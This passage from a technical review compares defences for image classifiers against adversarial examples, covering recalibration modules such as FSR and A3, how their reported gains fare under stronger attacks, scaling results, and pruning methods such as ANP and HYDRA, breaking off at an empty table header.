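Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue against switching features off in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, because an activation that an attack has distorted may still carry information about the image. They draw on Andrew Ilyas and others, who showed in 2019 that a network can learn to classify from features that attackers easily manipulate. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat doubles the activation of a channel that responds to fur. Halving the activation would remove the distortion and keep the evidence of fur, which setting it to zero would destroy. However, the right correction is hard to find from the attacked image alone.

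Their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), sits after the last group of residual blocks in a ResNet-18. It works on single elements, each of which is one channel's activation at one position:

1. A small convolutional network gives each element a robustness score r.
2. A mask m, close to 1 for high scores and 0 for low ones, splits the features f into a robust part $f^+ = m f$ and a fragile part $f^- = (1-m)f$.
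3. A second small network, R, computes a correction from the fragile part.
4. The module adds the robust part, the fragile part and the correction, and passes on the sum.

Since the two parts add up to the original features, the output is

$$\tilde f = f^+ + f^- + (1-m)\,R(f^-) = f + (1-m)\,R(f^-)$$

FSR leaves trusted elements almost unchanged and adds a learned correction to the others instead of removing them outright. The correction can weaken, strengthen or reverse them.

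A mask of zeros and ones would have no useful gradient, so the scoring network could not learn from it and attackers would face gradient masking. Kim and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth and random substitute. Their formula simplifies to

$$m = \sigma\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution and τ = 0.1 makes most masks nearly 0 or 1. In training, the mask exceeds one half with probability σ(r). An element with a score of −0.3, for example, counts as robust in 43 per cent of draws. At test time Kim and colleagues give both noise terms the same fixed value, so they cancel out and the mask becomes σ(10r), or 0.05 for this element. The finished network is deterministic, and an attacker has no randomness to average away.

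Two additional losses train the module, using an auxiliary classifier h:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{CE}(h(f^+), y) + \mathrm{CE}(h(f^-), y'), \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \mathrm{CE}(h(\tilde f^-), y)$$

Here y is the true class, y′ is the wrong class with the highest final score, and $\tilde f^-$ is the fragile part after correction. The separation loss sorts elements by whether they support y or y′. The recalibration loss then trains R to make the fragile elements support y. The true label is used only in the losses, so the mask cannot pass it to later layers, as it can in CAS.

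### How much recalibration adds

Kim and colleagues trained versions of FSR with one stage missing, using an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 48.22 | 44.11 |
| Fragile elements removed, no recalibration | 50.06 | 44.96 |
| All elements recalibrated, no separation | 50.71 | 45.47 |
| Full FSR | 52.47 | 46.41 |

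Under AutoAttack, recalibrating the fragile elements is 1.5 points better than removing them. But recalibrating everything, without trying to find the fragile elements, achieves 1.4 of the 2.3 points gained by the full method (FSR), so more than half of the benefit may come from the additional layers and the auxiliary loss. FSR adds 1.26 million parameters to a network of 11.17 million, and these comparisons don't include a network with the same number of extra ordinary layers. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly object that the recalibration layers differ little from the rest of the network.

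There is better evidence that fragile elements carry information. When Kim and colleagues passed only the fragile part to the final layers, accuracy under AutoAttack was 28.39 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing, even though training had pushed this part towards a wrong class. Recalibration raised its accuracy to 44.52 per cent. The robust part alone reached 45.82 per cent, only 0.6 points below the full output, so the recovered information mostly duplicated what was already in the robust part.

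FSR lowered clean accuracy from 85.02 to 81.46 per cent, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the module searching for damage in undamaged images. The benefit also varied between datasets. A supplement reports the share of images still classified correctly under all of FGSM, two lengths of PGD and the C&W loss. Averaged over three forms of adversarial training, FSR raised this share by 2.08 points on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but by only 0.67 points on CIFAR-100. With a hard mask in place of the Gumbel-softmax, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 44.26 per cent, almost the same as without FSR.

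Kim and colleagues checked that accuracy falls with more PGD steps and larger perturbation budgets, and that it reaches zero when the budget is unlimited. They report no attack aimed at the scoring network. FSR raised accuracy by 13 points, from 39.55 to 52.65 per cent, under NAttack, the query-based attack that failed against CAS, but by only 2.3 points under AutoAttack. The module therefore seems to hinder NAttack's search more than it removes adversarial examples.

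### Single elements in place of whole channels

CAS and CIFS multiply all the elements in a channel by the same number. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) argues that this discards useful information, and its journal version (2023) adds that an attack changes only some of the elements in a channel. Their method, EWAS, gives each element its own multiplier, taken from an auxiliary classifier's weights as in CAS. In a layer with 512 channels of 4 × 4 positions, each class has 8,192 multipliers, compared with 512 in CAS.

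This design does not fit the observation that motivated it. The multipliers are the same for every image that the auxiliary classifier labels a cat, so they cannot adjust to the elements that a particular attack has changed. If the "cat" mask weakens a channel in the top left corner, it does so wherever the cat is in the image. FSR's element-wise mask, by contrast, depends on the image.

On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, EWAS raised accuracy from 44.33 to 64.84 per cent under PGD-20 and from 44.70 to 82.35 per cent under the C&W loss, the latter only 2.4 points below clean accuracy. The two attacks are normally about equally strong, so a 17-point difference in accuracy suggests that one of them is failing. These results used a weight of only 0.01 for the auxiliary classifier in the joint loss. If the test attacks used the same loss, they targeted the final output almost entirely, and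 CAS also looked strongest against attacks of that kind. When the weight was 1, accuracy fell to 47.45 per cent under PGD-20 and 49.3 per cent under the C&W loss.

The paper also used a reduced AutoAttack, with one gradient attack and Square Attack. Plain adversarial training scored 39.35 per cent, EWAS 63.22 and CAS 65.31, so even on this test the finer mask (EWAS) did slightly worse than the coarser one (CAS). Gonçalves and colleagues later tested CAS with the full AutoAttack and measured a score about 22 points lower, so the reduced version was far too weak for this kind of defence.

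Fine-Grained Activation Alignment (FGAA), from Kuang and colleagues, uses nearly the same element-wise mask, with two modules in a ResNet-18. They compared it with masks that act on channels, on positions, or on channels and then positions. Clean accuracy was 64.31 per cent with the position mask and about 86 per cent with the others, which suggests class information lies more in which channels respond than in where. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 46.56 per cent with the channel mask, 59.94 with channels and then positions, and 62.18 with FGAA. These results seem to favour the element-wise mask, but Kuang and colleagues also varied the target of the attack.

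| Target of the attack | CAS, PGD-20 (%) | FGAA, PGD-20 (%) | CAS, C&W loss (%) | FGAA, C&W loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 89.79 | 92.34 | 89.73 | 92.17 |
| Joint loss, modules weighted 1 | 49.33 | 62.83 | 58.18 | 86.83 |
| Both modules, without the final output | 44.27 | 58.88 | 47.65 | 86.15 |
| First module only | 43.40 | 40.92 | 46.08 | 44.81 |
| Second module only | 89.65 | 92.75 | 88.95 | 91.49 |

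The results for CAS closely match the retest by Yan and colleagues, and FGAA has the same weakness to a greater degree. Attacking FGAA's final output leaves its accuracy six points above the clean figure of 86.19 per cent. Attacking only the first module lowers its accuracy to 40.92 per cent, which is below that of CAS under the same attack. With the C&W loss, both methods fall below the 46.78 per cent of plain adversarial training. Including the second module in the target makes the attack on FGAA ineffective, perhaps because that module's gradient is computed with the first mask held fixed.

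Kuang and colleagues used a joint loss with a weight of 2 for their main results, so those results do not reflect the most damaging target. Their AutoAttack scores, 62.68 per cent for FGAA and 56.20 per cent for plain adversarial training, are also implausible, because the plain network kept only 46.78 per cent under the C&W loss alone and AutoAttack should be at least as damaging.

Neither study shows that single elements are a better unit than channels. FSR's mask depends on the image as well as the predicted class, so a fairer test would be to train FSR with a channel-wise mask and leave everything else unchanged.

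### Amplification as a bad example

Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), published by Gonçalves and colleagues in June 2026, again operates on whole channels. Its module weakens suspect channels, and flipping one sign makes it strengthen them instead. The network uses the strengthened version only during training, as a bad example, and makes its predictions from the weakened version.

A3 averages each channel over its positions, multiplies the averages by a learned 512 × 512 matrix and turns the results into a mask m with the Gumbel-softmax. This matrix accounts for nearly all of the 0.27 million parameters that A3 adds. Unlike in FSR, a mask value of 1 generally marks a channel for weakening. Let $s_1$ be the total size of all activations and $s_2$ the total for the marked channels. A3 computes

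$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad \text{Scale}_c = f\,m_c + (1-f)(1-m_c)$$

and multiplies each channel c by $1 - \text{Scale}_c$ to attenuate it, or by $1 + \text{Scale}_c$ to amplify it. Attenuation thus multiplies marked channels by 1 − f and the rest by f.

If the activations add up to 1,000 and the marked channels supply half of this, f is 0.90, so attenuation keeps 10 per cent of each marked channel and 90 per cent of the others. The simple ratio $s_2/s_1$ would give 0.5 and scale all channels equally, so the logarithm causes the difference between the groups. If the marked channels supply only 10 of the 1,000, f is 0.35 and the effect reverses: marked channels keep 65 per cent and the others 35. Both groups are scaled equally when the marked channels supply about 31, or 3 per cent of the total.

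Two losses use the amplified version. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\; \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{att}}^{\text{adv}}, y) - \mathrm{CE}(p_{\text{amp}}, y)\right)$$

where $p_{\text{att}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the prediction for an adversarial image after attenuation and $p_{\text{amp}}$ is the prediction for the clean image after amplification. The loss is zero once the attenuated prediction is at least as good as the amplified one. Training can achieve this by improving the first or by spoiling the second.

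The contrastive loss compares the logits l by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(l_{\text{att}}^{\text{adv}},\, l_{\text{att}})/10}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(l_{\text{att}}^{\text{adv}},\, l_{\text{att}})/10} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(l_{\text{att}}^{\text{adv}},\, l_{\text{amp}})/10}}$$

This loss pulls the attenuated logits of an adversarial image towards those of its clean version and away from the amplified logits. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, and dividing them by 10 keeps the loss between 0.60 and 0.80, so its pull is weak and nearly constant. Gonçalves and colleagues multiply this loss by 5. The full objective adds both losses to the ordinary adversarial training loss.

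### The 2026 comparison

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained the earlier modules using their designers' code and tested each with the full AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy (%) after standard adversarial training. WRN is a WideResNet-34-10.

| Module | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN | CIFAR-100, WRN | Tiny ImageNet, WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
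| None | 44.28 | 21.26 | 16.42 | 48.18 | 23.70 | 18.79 |
| CAS | 43.40 | 20.12 | 15.19 | 46.62 | 22.37 | 17.36 |
| CIFS | 43.65 | 20.41 | 15.73 | 46.59 | 22.63 | 17.09 |
| FSR | 45.92 | 21.94 | 16.60 | 48.80 | 22.28 | 19.28 |
| A3 | 47.28 | 24.36 | 18.25 | 51.62 | 27.68 | 20.43 |

With a ResNet-18, the methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. With the larger network, CAS and CIFS swapped places twice by small margins, and FSR fell to last place on CIFAR-100. Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the tests with TRADES and MART, bringing the total to 18 combinations of dataset, network and training method. CAS and CIFS scored below the plain network in all 18, while FSR scored above it in 14 and A3 in all 18. A module called EMFF, which combines features from several layers according to their estimated uncertainty, beat A3 in two of the combinations.

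A3's lead is consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the tables don show how much results vary across repeated training runs. The comparison, made by a different team using the complete AutoAttack, also supports the retest of CAS. It does not establish that rescaling is better than removal in general, because the modules differ in their losses as well as in how they treat channels.

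### Most of A3's gain comes from training

To separate the module's effect from that of training, Gonçalves and colleagues changed only the module's test-time behaviour in the ResNet-18 trained with A3 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W loss (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without A3 | 85.04 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
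| Marked channels removed | 85.04 | 51.02 | 51.22 | 46.55 |
| Channels amplified | 84.16 | 50.38 | 50.69 | 45.92 |
| Channels attenuated (normal use) | 84.37 | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

A network trained with A3 keeps 2.4 points of its 3.0-point gain under AutoAttack when the module is turned off. Attenuating the marked channels adds only 0.6 points, and removing them is 0.7 points worse than attenuating them. Even amplifying them, which is supposed to degrade the predictions, leaves the network 1.6 points more robust than one trained without A3.

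A3 still reached 47.02 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack when placed after the first group of residual blocks, where channels carry little information about the class. Its benefit therefore does not depend much on weakening class-related channels near the output.

The losses are a more likely source. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.41 per cent without the ranking loss, and 46.73 per cent when a second copy of the ordinary loss on adversarial images replaced it. So the comparison with the amplified version adds about half a point, which is roughly the standard error of a score on 10,000 test images.

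### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

A3 scores 11.4 points higher under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. The gap is 4.8 points both for the plain network and for the A3 network with its module off, so attenuation at test time produces the extra 6.6 points. Attenuation adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.7 under the C&W loss.

One possible cause is that attenuation makes the network less confident. Multiplying all channels by the same factor would shrink the logits without changing their order, apart from the effect of the biases, but it would change the gradient that PGD follows. For a true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

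$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,\nabla_x (s_k - s_y)$$

so each wrong class k pulls the attack in proportion to its probability $p_k$. Smaller logits spread the probability over more classes. PGD then tries to raise many wrong classes at once, although raising one would be enough. The C&W loss avoids this by targeting the strongest rival. A3's confidence scores fit this explanation: under PGD-20, average confidence in correct answers was 80 per cent for the plain network and 61 per cent with attenuation. An attacker could test it by multiplying the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

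Noise in the mask is another possible cause. Kim and colleagues fix the Gumbel noise at test time, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not say, in the paper or its supplement, whether A3 does the same. If A3 keeps drawing noise, each attack step uses the gradient for one mask and the network then classifies with another. With a hard mask, which has no noise, PGD-20 accuracy was 52.23 per cent, 6.4 points lower than with the Gumbel mask, while AutoAttack accuracy was only 0.5 points lower. This fits the noise explanation, but noise should also hinder an attack on the C&W loss, where attenuation adds little. The network with the hard mask was also trained separately, so the differences in accuracy may not come only from the mask.

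The supplement checks for gradient masking. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps, up to 200, and as the perturbation budget grows to 64/255, and Square Attack does less damage than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. These results make severe masking unlikely. The supplement doesn't include an adaptive attack, which could average gradients over mask draws, or compute adversarial examples with the module off and test them on the complete network. Counting an image as robust only if it survives every version of the attack would show whether the last 0.6 points are real.

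Similarly small gains from another method disappeared under an adaptive attack. MeanSparse, which is listed on RobustBench, is an operator added to a trained network to remove small variations of each feature around its mean. It raised the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, but an attack that used BPDA to bypass the operator reduced this to 73.10 per cent, below the AutoAttack result without MeanSparse. Another CIFAR-10 model rose from 71.07 to 72.08 per cent with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94 per cent under the adaptive attack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records 42.67 per cent without the operator, 44.78 per cent with it and 42.25 per cent after the adaptive attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so it still lists MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

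### Better training, more data and larger networks

A3 looks less impressive when compared with other ways of training the same network. In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no module scored 46.98 per cent under AutoAttack, only 0.3 points less than one trained with standard adversarial training and A3. Combining A3 with TRADES gave 49.27 per cent.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reached 50.45 per cent with a ResNet-18 and single-step adversarial training. The method penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits, and resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops. On CIFAR-100 it scored 27.15 per cent, compared with 24.36 for A3. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without additional or synthetic images reaches 52.48 per cent, with a better strategy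 for augmenting the training images.

Synthetic images and larger networks bring much bigger gains. The table uses RobustBench's lowest known robust accuracy for each CIFAR-10 model. The smallest network is a ResNet-18 or a close variant.

| Additional training images | ResNet-18 (%) | WideResNet-28-10 (%) | WideResNet-70-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.48 | – | 57.14 |
| 1 million synthetic | 56.66 | 60.73 | 64.20 |
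| 100 million synthetic | 58.50 | 63.38 | 66.10 |
| 20 or 50 million from better image generators | – | 67.31 | 70.69 |

Each of the last three rows comes from a single paper, so differences within a row mainly reflect network size. With 100 million synthetic images, the largest network is 7.6 points more robust than the smallest. Differences down a column also reflect changes in training method. Even so, the last row has fewer images than the row above it but higher accuracy, which suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as their number.

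In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted formulas that predict the loss from network size, dataset size and data quality. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69 per cent for the earlier network of 267 million. Their largest model, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack and 93.68 per cent clean accuracy.

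That model still holds the CIFAR-10 record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first, and Bunzel found that the newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard dates from 2024. It is 26 points more robust than the ResNet-18 with A3, but it took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, so it is weak evidence of what a small network can achieve. Small networks also lose more clean accuracy than large ones when made robust. Bunzel reports 93.02 per cent clean accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-18, almost nine points above the one with A3.

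Bartoldson and colleagues predict that, with more scale, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 per cent, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. Part of this limit comes from the benchmark. They showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would also be about 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training and better architectures. A module like A3 could help improve architectures, but Gonçalves and colleagues tested it only on networks up to a WideResNet-34-10, and on none of the large synthetic datasets used to achieve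 the leading results.

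## Does pruning a network make it more robust?

Pruning makes a network smaller, but the networks with the highest robust accuracy are large. Pruning an ordinary network gives almost no protection against PGD. An adversarially trained network usually keeps most of its robustness on CIFAR-10 until about 90 per cent of its weights are pruned, and loses several points of robust accuracy at 99 per cent. The reported gains from pruning are mostly small, and the pruned networks received extra training that the full networks did not.

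### One subnetwork instead of many

Dropout and pruning both multiply parts of a network by zeros and ones. For a layer of 512 channels, dropout samples from $2^{512}$ possible subnetworks that share the same weights, and normally restores the full layer at test time. Pruning settles on one mask, keeps that subnetwork and discards the rest. In its general form, it looks for

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \lVert m\rVert_0 \le k} L(\theta \odot m)$$

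where θ stands for the network's p weights, m has one entry per weight, and at most k entries are 1. There are too many masks to try them all, so every method needs a shortcut. The simplest, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Most methods then fine-tune the remaining weights by training a little longer. The finished network is fixed, unlike one with stochastic activation pruning.

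Which features magnitude pruning removes depends on how the network was trained. In the earlier linear example with four strong features and 96 weak ones, an ordinary penalty on squared weights gives each strong feature a weight of about 2.0 and each weak one about 0.2, so pruning removes the weak features. Once the remaining weights have grown to restore the score of 10, an $L_\infty$ attack with ε = 0.05 lowers the score by 0.5 points, compared with 1.4 before pruning. Dropout makes all 100 features contribute equally, so each strong feature gets a weight of 0.1 and each weak one gets 1.0. Pruning the four smallest weights then removes the strong features, and once the score is restored, the attack lowers it by 5 points, compared with 4.8 before pruning.

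### Removing weights and removing channels

The last convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 each have 512 filters of 4,608 weights. Weight pruning that removes 90 per cent of the weights evenly leaves about 461 in each filter, and the layer still produces 512 channels. Channel pruning removes whole filters. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* that this leaves the matching slice of every filter in the next layer without input, so that slice can be removed too. Halving the channels in every layer therefore leaves about a quarter of the weights. According to *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), channel pruning suits ordinary hardware, whereas weight pruning reaches higher sparsity (the share of weights removed) but makes memory access irregular.

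Removing weights does not necessarily reduce the number of active units. Suppose a ReLU unit receives two inputs of 1 with weights of 2 and −3. Their weighted sum is −1, so the unit outputs zero. Removing the weight of −3 raises the sum to 2, and the unit becomes active. We can therefore infer little about sparse activations from a claim about sparse weights, and each needs its own test.

### Pruning an ordinary network

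Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, examined both kinds of sparsity in networks without adversarial training. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes, they measured robustness in two ways: $r_\infty$ is accuracy under FGSM, and $r_2$ is the average Euclidean distance to the decision boundary, counting misclassified examples as zero. They proved that

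$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\lVert w\rVert_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}$$

where t is clean accuracy and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average correctly classified examples of the two classes. A sparse w tends to have a small $\lVert w\rVert_1$, which raises the second expression. But that expression is only an upper limit, and raising it need not raise accuracy under attack. In their experiments on handwritten digits, pruning did raise FGSM accuracy. The average distance to the boundary fell slightly from the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001.

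For a network with ReLUs, they bounded the local Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the predicted class's lead over another class can change as the input moves. A lead of g is safe against any nearby perturbation smaller than g/L. If pruning removes each weight in layer j independently with probability $\alpha_j$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le c\,\bigl(1 - \eta(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{d-1})\bigr)$$

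where c depends on the weights before pruning and η increases with every $\alpha_j$. The bound therefore improves as pruning increases, but for an unhelpful reason. In the proof, η comes from the chance that pruning leaves the whole last hidden layer inactive, in which case the network gives every image the same answer. Take a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, remove 90 per cent of the weights, and let each of the 300 units have an even chance of being inactive. The proof's estimate for silencing a single unit in the next layer is then $0.95^{300}$, or about one in five million, and all 100 would have to fall silent together. The bound also leaves out the lead g, which pruning can reduce, and fine-tuning, which can enlarge the remaining weights.

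The more recent theoretical paper *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) argues instead that compressibility harms robustness insofar as it raises operator norms and creates vulnerable directions among the hidden features. A layer's operator norm measures how far it can stretch its input. For example, a layer that passes on two features, each with a weight of 1, never stretches a perturbation. If training puts the same total squared weight on one feature, its weight becomes √2, and the layer can stretch a perturbation by 41 per cent. Pruning need not have this effect, and the paper reports that two successful robust pruning methods indirectly control these norms.

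Guo and colleagues pruned four kinds of network on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In each round they removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. They attacked it with FGSM, a randomised version of FGSM, C&W and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Moderate sparsity improved both accuracy under FGSM and the average DeepFool distance, while excessive sparsity reduced them, sometimes before clean accuracy fell. They also tested two networks compressed in earlier work. Removing 99.1 per cent of the weights from a small convolutional network lowered its FGSM accuracy from 78.9 to 67.9 per cent and its average DeepFool distance from 2.72 to 1.74. Removing 98.2 per cent from a fully connected network raised its FGSM accuracy from 26.6 to 38.2 per cent but lowered its DeepFool distance from 1.39 to 1.11.

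To test sparse activations, they penalised the sum of the activations during training. Raising the share of inactive units before the last layer of the fully connected network from 45 to 76 per cent improved FGSM accuracy from 28.6 to 39.9 per cent. At 95 per cent, FGSM accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points throughout, so it barely showed the drop in robustness.

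None of these tests used PGD, and little of the benefit remains under it. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, pruned ordinary networks as a baseline for their method. On CIFAR-10, a full VGG-16 (a convolutional network without residual connections) had 13.8 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 14.3 per cent after 76 per cent of its units were removed. On handwritten digits, the full and pruned networks both scored zero.

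### Why small networks fail at adversarial training

Because pruning alone does little, later work combines it with adversarial training, which needs a larger network than ordinary training does. Ye and colleagues trained a tiny digit classifier with two filters in its first layer and four in its second. It reached 98.25 per cent clean accuracy with ordinary training, but after adversarial training its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.35 per cent, about what it would get by choosing the same digit for every image. They tried seven ways of setting the starting weights, with ten random seeds each, and only two of the 70 runs succeeded.

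The same tiny architecture can be robust when it is pruned from a larger network. Ye and colleagues combined adversarial training with channel pruning. They alternated between training the weights on PGD examples while pulling them towards a sparse copy, and updating that copy by keeping only the filters with the largest weights. Starting with eight times as many filters per layer, they produced a network of the tiny size with 97.31 per cent clean and 92.16 per cent robust accuracy. The small network therefore had enough capacity to be robust, but adversarial training from scratch had failed to find suitable weights. They observed that this training usually got stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although better solutions exist.

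On CIFAR-10, the smallest version of a simple convolutional network also failed to train adversarially from scratch. Versions of ResNet-18 with fewer filters in every layer did train, but were less robust than pruned versions of the same size, as the table shows. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attack.

| Filters per layer | From scratch, clean (%) | From scratch, robust (%) | Pruned from full size, clean (%) | Pruned from full size, robust (%) |
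|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 57.16 | 34.40 | 64.17 | 37.99 |
| One eighth | 71.16 | 42.45 | 71.80 | 42.86 |
| One quarter | 77.35 | 44.99 | 78.85 | 47.19 |
| One half | 77.26 | 47.28 | 81.83 | 48.00 |
| All | 82.71 | 49.31 | – | – |

At every size, pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than networks trained from scratch, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. None of the pruned ResNets beat the full one. Removing half of the filters lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing three quarters lowered it by 2.1. These results therefore support pruning a large network to get a small robust one, but not pruning to improve on the large network's robustness.

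Robustness also falls more than clean accuracy when a network is sparse from the start. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained small networks with 75 per cent of the weights missing. Clean accuracy fell to 92 per cent of the full network's value, and robust accuracy to 74 per cent.

### Learning which channels to drop

Madaan and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to hidden features that amplify small changes in the input. They define a feature's vulnerability as the average difference between its values on a clean image x and its attacked version $\tilde x$:

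$$v_k = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_k(x) - z_k(\tilde x)\rVert$$

A network's vulnerability V is the average of these values over the features in each layer and then over the layers. Ozfatura and colleagues later used a similar measure to choose features separately for each image. Adversarial Neural Pruning (ANP) learns one mask for all images, starting from an ordinary trained network:

1. Give each channel k a probability $\pi_k$ of being kept, and draw a multiplier $m_k$ between 0 and 1.
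2. Run PGD on the masked network to make adversarial images.
3. Update the mask's parameters to reduce the loss on these images, with a penalty that favours sparse masks.
4. Update the weights to reduce the classification loss on clean and adversarial images. The full method, ANP-VS, adds λV to this loss, a term called vulnerability suppression.

The multiplier is the same smooth random switch as the mask in FSR, with $\log\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k}$ in place of the robustness score r. The probabilities $\pi_k$ are also random, and ANP learns their distribution for each channel. ANP therefore combines random masks during training, as in dropout, with permanent removal at the end.

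The purpose is to remove vulnerable features, but the mask's loss does not contain $v_k$, so step 3 removes channels that the network can spare when classifying adversarial images, whether or not those channels change much under attack. The table shows results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.03 and 40 PGD steps.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-40 (%) | Vulnerability V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.50 | 49.85 | 0.050 |
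| Adversarial training of a pre-trained network | 87.50 | 52.25 | 0.041 |
| Bayesian network with adversarial training | 86.69 | 51.87 | 0.267 |
| Adversarial training with vulnerability suppression | 87.44 | 51.52 | 0.024 |
| ANP | 88.36 | 55.63 | 0.022 |
| ANP-VS | 88.18 | 56.21 | 0.016 |

ANP-VS removes 76.5 per cent of the units and still gains 6.4 points over plain adversarial training. But ANP-VS starts from a trained network, so its 4.0-point gain over the pre-trained baseline is a fairer comparison. On CIFAR-100, with 66.8 per cent of the units removed, the gain over that baseline is 2.5 points. Robustness declined once sparsity passed about 80 per cent.

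Lower vulnerability (V) does not explain these gains. Suppression alone brings V almost as low as ANP does, but its robust accuracy is about four points lower. The Bayesian network, which treats its weights as random variables, has five times the V of ordinary adversarial training, yet its robust accuracy is two points higher. V also depends on scale, so halving every activation in a layer and doubling the next layer's weights would lower it without changing any predictions. Removing any channel also eliminates its contribution to V.

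The random masks could account for some of the improvement. Madaan and colleagues also pruned a network first and then trained it adversarially with a fixed mask. It was only marginally more robust than a network given plain adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was lower. Adversarial training with random masks but no final pruning would show whether pruning itself contributes anything.

The white-box tests used only PGD. Accuracy stayed at 56.2 per cent after 1,000 steps, so the attack probably did not stop too early, but AutoAttack might still have lowered it. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) retested other pruning methods with AutoAttack, but not ANP-VS. Where it compared its results with published PGD figures, AutoAttack gave robust accuracies 1.7 to 6.4 points lower. A gain of four points lies within that range, so the PGD results alone cannot establish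 it.

### Choosing weights by the robust loss

HYDRA prunes single weights. Sehwag and colleagues object that magnitude pruning assumes small weights to be unimportant, whatever the network has to do. A small weight may matter little on clean images and a lot under attack. HYDRA lets the adversarial loss decide:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight an importance score, initially in proportion to the weight itself.
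3. Keep the weights fixed and train the scores for 20 epochs. The forward pass uses only the k weights whose scores are largest in magnitude, and the backward pass updates all the scores.
4. Remove the weights with the lowest scores for good.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

The choice of the top k has no useful derivative, so the backward pass treats it as if it left the scores unchanged. This is the same trick as BPDA, used here for training instead of attack. A removed weight can therefore return if its score rises before step 4. The starting scores for layer i are

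$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_i}}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta_i|}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of inputs to each unit. HYDRA thus begins with the selection that magnitude pruning would make and improves on it. The starting point proved essential. With 99 per cent of the weights removed from a VGG-16, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 41.7 per cent, compared with at most 36.8 per cent from random starting scores and 34.1 per cent with magnitude pruning. A network of the same sparsity trained from scratch reached 24.6 per cent.

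The table compares these original results with the retest by Piras and colleagues. Sehwag and colleagues trained with 500,000 additional images and Piras and colleagues did not, so only differences within a column show the effect of pruning.

| Weights removed | VGG-16, original, clean (%) | VGG-16, original, PGD-50 (%) | VGG-16, retest, clean (%) | VGG-16, retest, AutoAttack (%) | ResNet-18, retest, clean (%) | ResNet-18, retest, AutoAttack (%) |
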